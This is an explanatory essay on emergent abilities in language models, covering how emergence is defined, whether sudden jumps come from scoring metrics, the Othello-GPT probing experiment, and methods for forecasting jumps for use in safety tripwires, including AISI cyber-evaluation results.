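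This definition is much closer to a test. A tester runs a benchmark on models of increasing size, and the ability counts as emergent if the small models do no better than guessing and the large ones do much better. But as CSET points out, the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. Without them, the definition would cover any skill that improves gradually from nothing, like the basketball skills a professional player lacked at age five.

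The definition doesn't specify how far above guessing a score must be, so two papers disagree about the size at which three-digit addition emerged in OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models. Wei and colleagues' table lists three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where the addition score was 8%. *Large Language Models and Emergence* calls that only a slight improvement and places the sudden jump at 175 billion parameters, where the score was 80%. The larger model used more than thirteen times as much training compute.

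"Not present" is just as vague. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, guessing earns 25%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, a little better than chance, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. On a test of 10,000 such questions, guessing would produce a score above 26% only about 1% of the time. A statistical test could therefore detect some ability in a model that appears to have none on a chart.

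The result also depends on which models are tested. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, Google's LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored close to random, but Google's newer PaLM model did better than random with only 62 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. They also report that one method of training models to follow instructions worked only in models with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers later got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. The test therefore needs a series of models that differ only in size, and a positive result applies only to models built the same way.

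Sometimes a network's structure determines whether an ability is present. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. This closely fits "not present, then present". But anyone who knows the minimum can tell in advance which models have too few layers, so the change need not be a surprise.

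### Why "unexpected" needs a forecast

In *Emergent Properties*, a set of notes last updated in July 2025, the statistician Cosma Shalizi observes that we can't establish that a property is unpredictable in general, only that we can't predict it with our current abilities. A test for unexpected abilities therefore has to specify whose expectations count.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame, and recommended trying a different design. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major design changes they had suggested. Whether that result was surprising would have depended on whether the observer blamed the design or expected further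 scaling to be enough.

Suppose two forecasters know only that the 6-billion-parameter model scored 1% on addition and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%. One assumes that the score rises by the same number of points each time size is multiplied by a given factor, and predicts about 32% at 175 billion. The other assumes that the odds of a right answer, which rose from 1:99 to 8:92, are multiplied by a constant factor each time, and predicts about 99%. The actual score was 80%, which would be surprisingly high to the first forecaster and disappointing to the second. Both methods are reasonable, and two data points can't show which is better.

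OpenAI's clause on unexpected increases does not include a written forecast. To make the clause testable, a forecast would have to specify the smaller models used, the method of extrapolation, and the margin that counts as a surprise. Evaluators could then determine whether an increase was unexpected, but the result would depend as much on the forecasting method as on the model. A careless forecast would cause many abilities to be classified as emergent.

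"Novel" needs a similar baseline. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) lists the assumptions behind a claim of a new ability: that the ability is general, that simpler models lack it, and that the model isn't relying on memorised answers or other shortcuts. The paper concludes that nobody had conclusively verified any of these assumptions for language models. To check that simpler models lack the ability, a tester has to put as much effort into eliciting it from them as from the new model, because otherwise the effect of a better prompt can be mistaken for a new ability.

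Under another of Chalmers's definitions, a property is emergent if it is interesting and the designer wasn't aiming for it. He borrows the example of a computer system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users, although nobody designed that number into it. A tester can apply this definition to a system with a written specification, but developers want their language models to be good at almost everything. If that broad goal covers every useful skill, then none of them is emergent, but if developers have to specify a skill individually for it to count as a goal, nearly all of them are.

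### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who come from complexity science and neuroscience, require emergence to involve a coarse-graining, meaning a few summary variables that predict what the system will do without the microscopic detail. They reject both surprise and sudden improvement as the mark of emergence. Their criterion fits the flow of water, which engineers can predict from quantities such as total mass and pressure without following each molecule.

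The paper lists five conditions and reserves the word "emergence" for cases that meet at least one. It gives no numerical cut-offs. The last column of this table suggests what a tester might look for in a language model.

| Condition | What it requires | What a tester might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more of the same components creates a new internal organisation with a simpler description | A change in the statistical pattern of the weights as models grow |
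| Criticality | A rapid or discontinuous change produces the new organisation | An order parameter, a quantity that shows which phase a system is in, that changes sharply at some scale |
| Compression | The system uses a compressed internal representation | A few internal variables that predict the outputs, and that change the outputs when edited |
| Novel bases | A small internal "alphabet" encodes regularities | A small set of reusable components that combine to represent many inputs |
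| Generalisation | Abilities gained on one task help with different tasks | Success on tasks that differ in kind from the training data |

The answer depends heavily on which conditions the tester picks. A smoothly improving model could meet the compression condition and fail the criticality one. Four of the five conditions also require looking inside the network, and testing for generalisation requires knowing what was in the training data, which outsiders usually don't know.

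The paper calls for looking inside a system because it distinguishes between two kinds. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as gases and crystals, many simple parts follow simple rules and produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage when squeezed, although nothing designed or selected its atoms for that purpose. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as organisms, economies and language models, absorb complex structure from their surroundings. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model individually, using vast amounts of human writing, so an impressive ability may have been put there piece by piece. Nobody calls a pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic emergent, because engineers built the methods in.

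They therefore argue that behaviour alone can't establish emergence in a trained system. For example, a computer program may do nothing useful until its final control loop is in place and then work perfectly. Its performance jumps, but there is no new organisation for a simpler description to capture. They also doubt the comparison with phase transitions, because the temperature of water is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model refers to billions of interdependent parameters, a huge body of text, or both.

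Krakauer and colleagues cite unpublished work by Guth and Ménard as the right kind of evidence for emergence. The work studied a convolutional network, a type often used for images, whose error peaked at a certain model size and fell again at larger sizes. At the size where error peaked, the statistical pattern of the network's weights changed from one mathematical form to another. Krakauer and colleagues count this as an emergent capability because the internal change came with better performance.

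Their warning about behaviour is sound, but the knowledge-in distinction is hard to apply. They write that if extensive training "programs" a property into a network, we would hardly call it emergent. But training produces everything a language model can do, and the paper gives no measurement that separates a programmed ability from an emergent one. CSET also starts from the fact that these abilities come from training, but counts all of them as emergent because nobody designs them directly. A tripwire couldn't use either view without further rules.

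### The Othello experiment

The closest thing to a worked test of the compression condition uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of moves in each game, not the rules or a picture of the board.

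After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation couldn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games and tested the model on games it couldn't have seen.

They then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They trained "probes", small separate classifiers that use the network's internal activity to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, which serves as the baseline, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time.

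A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. They then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board, and concluded that the representation plays a causal role in the predictions.

Krakauer and colleagues accept this as a possible case of emergence, but they call the causal evidence weak and cite another study that found the internal model to be a large "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb rather than one compact procedure.

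The first reservation seems too strong. Later researchers repeated the intervention with a simpler method, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that the board representation causally determines the model's outputs. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also treats such successful interventions as strong evidence that the model uses a stand-in for the board.

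The second reservation is more serious, but it mainly concerns how the network works out the board. A network could use hundreds of clumsy rules to work out the board and still rely on it to choose moves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research shows the model first computing the board and then using it to choose moves. One could check this directly by giving the network different sequences of moves that lead to the same board with the same player to move. If its predictions differed much, the network would be using information that the board leaves out.

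The experiment also shows how a tester can get a false negative. Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which can only add up weighted signals. These were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network, so the team concluded that any internal board had no simple linear form. Later researchers found that linear probes worked well when they labelled each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, which is how the network records it, rather than as black or white. The first team had missed a simple representation because it was looking for the wrong variables. Researchers knew to look for a board in Othello, but nobody has a similar list of the variables a large model might use to plan a cyberattack.

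### Jumps, internal models and danger

Othello-GPT is also an example of possible emergence without a jump. The original experiment didn't compare models of different sizes, but *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe could recover the board even from a single-layer network. The representation gets stronger with more layers. The program still missing its control loop is the reverse case, a jump without emergence. A jump may also come from the choice of metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on an all-or-nothing metric but rises steadily on a finer one. A test for jumps and a test for internal reorganisation can therefore give opposite results for the same model.

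Jumps are more directly connected to danger. CSET notes that a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that can't do it at all. An attacker gains little from software that nearly breaks into a bank, so the harm a model can do may rise suddenly even if its underlying skill improves gradually. Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that harmful abilities might appear abruptly as models grow, although their three main examples, arithmetic, exam questions and programming, were fairly harmless.

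But many risks grow without any jump. Wei and colleagues cite findings that larger models memorise more of their training data and that larger versions of GPT-3 were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods. They write that such risks matter whether or not they fit the definition of emergence.

The complexity-science definition has a less direct connection, through generalisation. If a model has a compact internal account of how a virus infects cells, it may be able to answer questions that no benchmark contains, in which case its test scores would understate what it can do. A model that relies on memorised answers is more likely to fail when a problem changes. Evidence of such an internal account would be a good reason to test more widely.

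A negative result would be weak evidence that a model is safe, however. Krakauer and colleagues themselves expect many abilities of language models to exceed human ones, as calculators do, without what they call emergent intelligence, meaning the ability to solve a broad range of problems with a few adaptable ideas. A model that had memorised a working recipe for a nerve agent might show no jump and no new internal organisation, but its developer would still need to keep the recipe from users.

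## Are sudden jumps in ability real, or made by the metric?

Some of the best-known jumps in language models' abilities came from how researchers scored the answers, but others remain when the scoring changes. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that an all-or-nothing metric, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, can make steady improvement look like a jump. Later experiments found jumps on continuous metrics too. Even a jump that comes only from the scoring can matter for safety, since some attacks also succeed only when every step is right.

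### How steady improvement becomes a sudden score

The argument starts from the simple scaling law given earlier, in which loss per token equals (N/c)^α. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token, so that probability is p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which climbs smoothly towards 1 as the number of parameters, N, grows. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the scorer gives a point only if all of them are right, and that errors are independent. The chance of earning the point is p^L. The same formula lies behind the twenty-step example in the first section. For a task with 50 steps, it gives these results:

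| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily down the table. But someone who requires all 50 steps to be right would see a nearly useless model become a fairly reliable one between the second and third rows, even though the chance of getting each step right rises by only four percentage points.

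Small test sets exaggerate the effect. The model in the top row would score zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time, and would then appear to lack the ability. Testing only a few large models also exaggerates the effect, because a curve with few points on its steep part appears to jump suddenly.

Multiple-choice questions have a cut-off too, even though they have no chain of steps. A model earns the point when it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines measured ability more generally as the probability that an underlying score exceeds a threshold. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle.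 The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

The formula does quite well on GPT-3's three-digit addition scores. If accuracy equals p^L, its negative logarithm should follow a power law in model size. Fitting that law to the scores of the two smaller models gives a prediction of about 72% for the largest, much closer to the actual 80% than either extrapolation in the previous section. But it is easy to pick a good formula when the answer is already known, and the rounding of the smallest model's score to 1% could alone put the prediction anywhere from 63% to 81%.

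### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. When they required every digit to be right, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, performance improved steadily with size.

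"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports results on the all-or-nothing metric with more test questions. Even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer. This fits the prediction that a model with per-token accuracy p gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. The result is good evidence about arithmetic, because the models stayed the same and only the measurement changed.

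Next they searched BIG-Bench for combinations of task, metric and model family in which the total improvement was large compared with the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergent abilities. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Jason Wei compiled by hand appeared under just two metrics: exact string match, which requires the whole answer to match, and multiple-choice grade.

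That 92% would be less striking if BIG-Bench used those two metrics for most of its tasks. A better test used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities.

The paper also warns that some leaps may appear by chance, because researchers could search through so many curves. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, there are nearly 90,000 curves. The paper's own figure of about a million is too high.

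Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced sudden jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result by giving credit only when a network classified several handwritten characters correctly in a row.

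The image experiments prove that a metric can create a sudden jump, and the arithmetic experiments make a strong case that one did in a famous example, but neither set proves that metrics created every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities. They also acknowledged that errors on different tokens aren't independent, and that they couldn't run their own tests on private models such as PaLM and Gopher.

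### When only the exact answer counts

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replied that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei saw little use in giving it partial credit and thought any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Koyejo and his co-authors took the opposite view. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) gives the example of 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34.

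Wei is right that partial credit can be arbitrary. If the right answer is 378, then 376 and 978 each have one wrong digit, although one is off by 2 and the other by 600. But a tester who can read the model's probabilities doesn't need partial credit. The probability of the exact right answer can be tiny and still measurable. If the answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, the logarithm of that probability is L times the logarithm of p, so it rises smoothly whenever p does. This gives the tester a gradual measure of what Wei wants to measure, which is the model's ability to get the answer exactly right.

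Wei accepted that a substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. In their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues had found that loss on some tasks improved while the usual scores stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict the later jumps from small models alone.

Wei also gave examples of jumps that don't seem to disappear when the metric changes. When models convert text into the phonetic alphabet, their loss has a large kink at the point where the ability appears. On some BIG-Bench tasks, several metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size. On others, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it suddenly improves, so extending the early trend would predict the wrong direction. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, similarly told Quanta Magazine that some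 jumps remain even when a task has one step or the metric is continuous.

### Jumps that remain on a continuous metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their training loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and maths problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

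The exam questions had four options each, so the researchers could check them with continuous metrics. The probability that a model gave to the right option also stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, but Du and colleagues had a good explanation for how the score can improve before a model knows anything about the answers. A model that picks one of the four options at random and gives it a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to give each option 25%, its score falls to 0.75. Above the loss threshold, the models in the study did no better than 0.75.

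A smooth metric can therefore record improvement in something other than the ability of interest. The same check applies to the LaMDA result, because better-calibrated guessing could explain part of the smooth improvement in its Brier score.

Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping, so regular tests would have caught the change early. The loss threshold of 2.2 is specific to their models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides text into tokens. Another developer would have to find its own threshold, and could do that only after some of its models had crossed it.

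The flat part of a curve may also hide changes that cancel out. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six datasets by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse before it got better, while performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse, and then improved steadily. These opposite trends partly cancelled out in the average. A developer who separated the questions by difficulty would see changes well before the overall score moved, but would still have to work out what those changes meant.

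*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a much larger comparison, which re-analysed results from a public leaderboard for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. However, combining many models can smooth out real jumps if they occur at different sizes in different model families. The analysis allowed for differences in architecture, but the models' training data would have differed too.

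In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the remaining jumps in behaviour come from real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Training the same model many times

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from 200 different random starting points at each size. They trained the networks to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

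As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded grew gradually. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that the chance of success at four successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score would rise smoothly from about 14% to 31%, 56% and 82%, even though each network would score either 5% or 90%. If someone trained only one network at each size, the most likely result would be two scores of 5% followed by two of 90%.

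To check whether the all-or-nothing score had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the groups remained. The split appeared abruptly, once a network had at least three layers or two attention heads (components that select which earlier tokens to use). Most runs at that size still failed. The ability had a real minimum size, but someone who trained only one network at each size would probably have overestimated it.

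They found a similar split in a real language model with 500 million parameters. They replaced its final layers with random ones 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some copies scored near 0% and the others at least 25%. When exam questions made up more than 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or more. The copies also fell into separate groups by their loss on the exam questions.

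This example is less alarming than it sounds, because a model would score about 25% by guessing. The copies near zero had not learned to answer in the required format. The jump was real, but much of it was an improvement in following instructions, which better elicitation might have produced without any new knowledge.

Newer work shows that multiplying probabilities across steps is not the only cause of sudden jumps. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that require a single token, so L is 1. They used small public models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten training runs at each size. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, and the timing varied between runs. Larger models usually learned the tasks earlier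 and in more of their runs.

Nobody has done this with the largest models, because training even one is expensive. If the same pattern holds for them, a developer's small test models could easily give false reassurance. If a model of a certain size has a 30% chance of learning a dangerous skill, a single test model will lack it 70% of the time. Five models trained from different starting points would all lack it only about 17% of the time, so repeated small runs would give much better warning than one.

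### Reasoning models and agents

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, often with a reward only for a correct final answer. Here an all-or-nothing score can cause a real jump in ability, because it also controls what the model learns. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task about once in 194 attempts, so it has very few successes to learn from. As it succeeds more often, it gets more rewards and improves faster.

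*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) explains this pattern mathematically. On each longer set of tasks, reward stays near zero for a long time, partly because the few rewards come from lucky guesses that teach the model nothing useful. Once the reward becomes visible, the model masters the tasks quickly. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters showed a similar plateau and sudden rise on several kinds of programming problems. The curves track only complete passes, so the underlying skill may have risen more smoothly than the curves do.

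For agents, which carry out long tasks, it is useful to rearrange p^L to calculate how many steps a model can complete at a given success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the formula H = ln(s)/ln(p), where H is the number of steps, s is the required success rate and p is the model's accuracy on each step. At a 50% success rate, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a short test, therefore makes the achievable task about ten times as long.

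The formula assumes that p stays constant during a task, but Sinha and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the first group they tested fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant p, a model would have to fail about one turn in twenty from the start to do that badly. Accuracy fell as the conversation got longer, and fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier answers.

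Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering in this way. Without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, could do more than 100. A developer who tested only single steps without reasoning could badly underestimate what the same base model could do after further training.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord applied the constant-rate idea to METR's tests of agents on tasks that take people different amounts of time. He proposed that each agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person, so doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that failure becomes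 less likely as an agent gets further into a task.

That conclusion is now in doubt as well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual curve of success against task length can't show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If some tasks are harder than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones, so the failure rate will seem to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help. In METR's data, these runs gave no clear support for a falling rate in any model. For five leading models in an older release of the data, they suggested a rising rate, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify.

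Estimating danger from the average success rate per step can understate it. Suppose a model's success rate per step is 99% on half of all 50-step tasks and 90% on the other half. The average is 94.5%, and raising that to the 50th power gives a 6% chance of completing a task. The true figure is about 31%, because the model completes most of the easier tasks. An attacker who can choose the target will look for the easier ones.

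### A gradual warning of a sudden danger

One test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has both a smooth measure, the average number of steps a model completes, and an all-or-nothing one, whether it finishes. The test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

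Complete attacks went from zero to more than half of all attempts within three models or versions, but the average number of steps completed had already given some warning. If a developer had set a tripwire at half the steps, Opus 4.6 would have set it off in February, about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A tripwire at 20 steps would not have gone off before the first model that could finish the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so finishing the test doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

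The constant-rate formula roughly fits these results. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended an attempt, averages of 16 and 22 steps would imply success rates of about 95.3% and 97.6% per step. At those rates, the models would complete the whole attack about 22% and 46% of the time, somewhat more often than they actually did. The later steps may be harder. Real attempts also differ from the formula because an agent can retry a failed step until it runs out of its token budget.

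A developer who wants to base a tripwire on a model's success rate per step has to know how many steps the harm requires. A model that succeeds 93% of the time on each step has less than a 3% chance of completing 50 steps but a 23% chance of completing 20. If a human expert does the hardest part, or an attacker finds a shortcut, the model could become dangerous earlier than the developer calculated.

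Small measurement errors matter more as models improve. A model with a 99% success rate per step would make two mistakes on average in a 200-step test. If it happened to make four, its success rate would appear to be 98%, and its estimated chance of completing 50 steps would fall from 61% to 36%. A continuous metric gives useful information much earlier than an all-or-nothing one, but it needs a large test set near the danger level.

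An attacker may also be able to try many times. The 90% model in the table has only a 0.5% chance of completing 50 steps in one attempt, but about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. That could be enough for a cyberattack if the attacker loses little from each failure and doesn't alert the target. Repeated attempts would be much less useful for a laboratory procedure that takes months and uses scarce materials.

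This evidence supports using continuous metrics in tripwires, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict when a jump will happen. Schaeffer and colleagues explained jumps that had already happened in existing models. To predict the next one, a developer would need to know how many steps the task requires, how the chance of success at each step will change, and how the steps depend on each other. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable in this sense, because the paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

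Barak points out that we may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until we have solved it. A developer might therefore forecast its next model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks the model will be able to do. AISI had several years of cyber results with a clear upward trend, but wrote in May 2026 that it could not tell from its evidence when AI would reach any particular capability threshold.

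## Can a jump in ability be forecast?

Researchers have predicted some jumps using only models too weak to show the ability, but only on specific tests and for models trained with slightly more compute. One method, tested on four benchmarks, worked for models with about two to four times the training compute of the ones it used. Researchers can forecast across much larger increases in compute once smaller models show part of the ability. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on a sixfold safety buffer, but the company dropped that figure a year later because it could not make the forecasts the buffer required.

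### Fine-tuning small models to bring the jump forward

If every existing model scores no better than guessing, there is no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed this by fine-tuning small models, which means training them a little further on examples of the task. The ability then appeared in models that had lacked it, and with more examples it appeared in weaker models. They measured how the jump shifted towards stronger models as the number of examples shrank, and extrapolated to the handful that an ordinary user might put in a prompt.

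In their formula, the score is A × max(E − L, 0) + B. L is the model's loss on its training text, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss below which the score starts to rise, and A is the slope of that rise. Fine-tuning on D examples changes E to k(log D)^α + C. The researchers fitted all the constants to results from small fine-tuned models, then set D to the number of examples in a normal prompt and calculated E.

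They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using copies saved at many points during training. They fitted the formula to the smallest model alone and checked it against the two larger ones. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then discarded the later copies of the small model to find out how early the method would have worked.

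| Benchmark | Content | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

With training compute growing four to five times a year, these distances amount to between five months and a year of warning.

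A forecast within the 0.1 margin can still be far off in model size. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to LLaMA 2, an older family of models from Meta, and APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the largest LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted a jump at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. On their scaling curve, going from the existing 70 billion parameters to 325 billion lowers the loss by only about 0.15, so an error of 0.1 at that size could mean being wrong about the required size by a factor of nearly three. Many of the errors on the four benchmarks were much smaller than 0.1, but nobody could check the APPS forecast, because it was for a larger model trained on the same data.

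Another drawback of the method for dangerous abilities is that someone has to write the training examples, often a few hundred of them, which is easy for school maths but unpleasant when the subject is nerve agents. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills. They contrast their results with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which covered a thousandfold increase in compute, but for abilities that smaller models already had.

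### Fitting one curve to many developers' models

A single developer usually has only three to five sizes of the same model, which is too few to tell a steep curve from a sudden jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about a hundred public models instead. Some developers get much more ability out of the same compute than others, so the researchers couldn't simply plot scores against compute.

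They replaced compute with a few summary scores from principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique for finding the weighted combinations of benchmark results that account for most of the differences between models. Across 77 models, one combination, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Within each model family, the main summary score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then assumed that the log-odds of success on a harder task are a weighted sum of the summary scores plus a constant, so the predicted success rate follows an S-shaped curve.

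Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, then tested them on 30 models trained with more. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both of which Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. The curves predicted the rise in scores well, often from models that scored only slightly above chance, while predictions from compute alone were much worse. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, and the predictions were again good. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because the formulas could not have been adjusted to fit models that did not yet exist.

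However, the formulas need the new model's own scores on simple benchmarks. The September check confirmed that performance on the harder tasks can be predicted from performance on easier ones, but it didn't require anyone to foresee how good the new models would be. To make a forecast before training, a developer would first have to predict the summary scores from compute, and that relation differs between model families. After training, the method can help a developer spot unexpected abilities. If a model does far better on a cyberattack test than its ordinary scores imply, the developer should investigate.

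Newer methods have extended the range of these forecasts. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used signals from expert solutions instead of overall loss to predict accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. Models with similar compute differ widely depending on how developers refine them after training, so *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper boundary of what models with a given amount of compute can do. This boundary is the more useful quantity for safety because a determined attacker will use the best available refinements.

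### Why many forecasts fail

These successes may give too favourable a picture, because a benchmark that nobody can predict is less likely to be chosen as a demonstration. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores followed loss closely enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend or suddenly jumped.

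Small choices in the set-up also changed the results. On one benchmark, measuring loss on code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. Performance on CommonsenseQA was erratic in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used a different number of answer options. Performance on a third benchmark seemed to have no trend until Lourie and colleagues looked at models with a wider range of losses.

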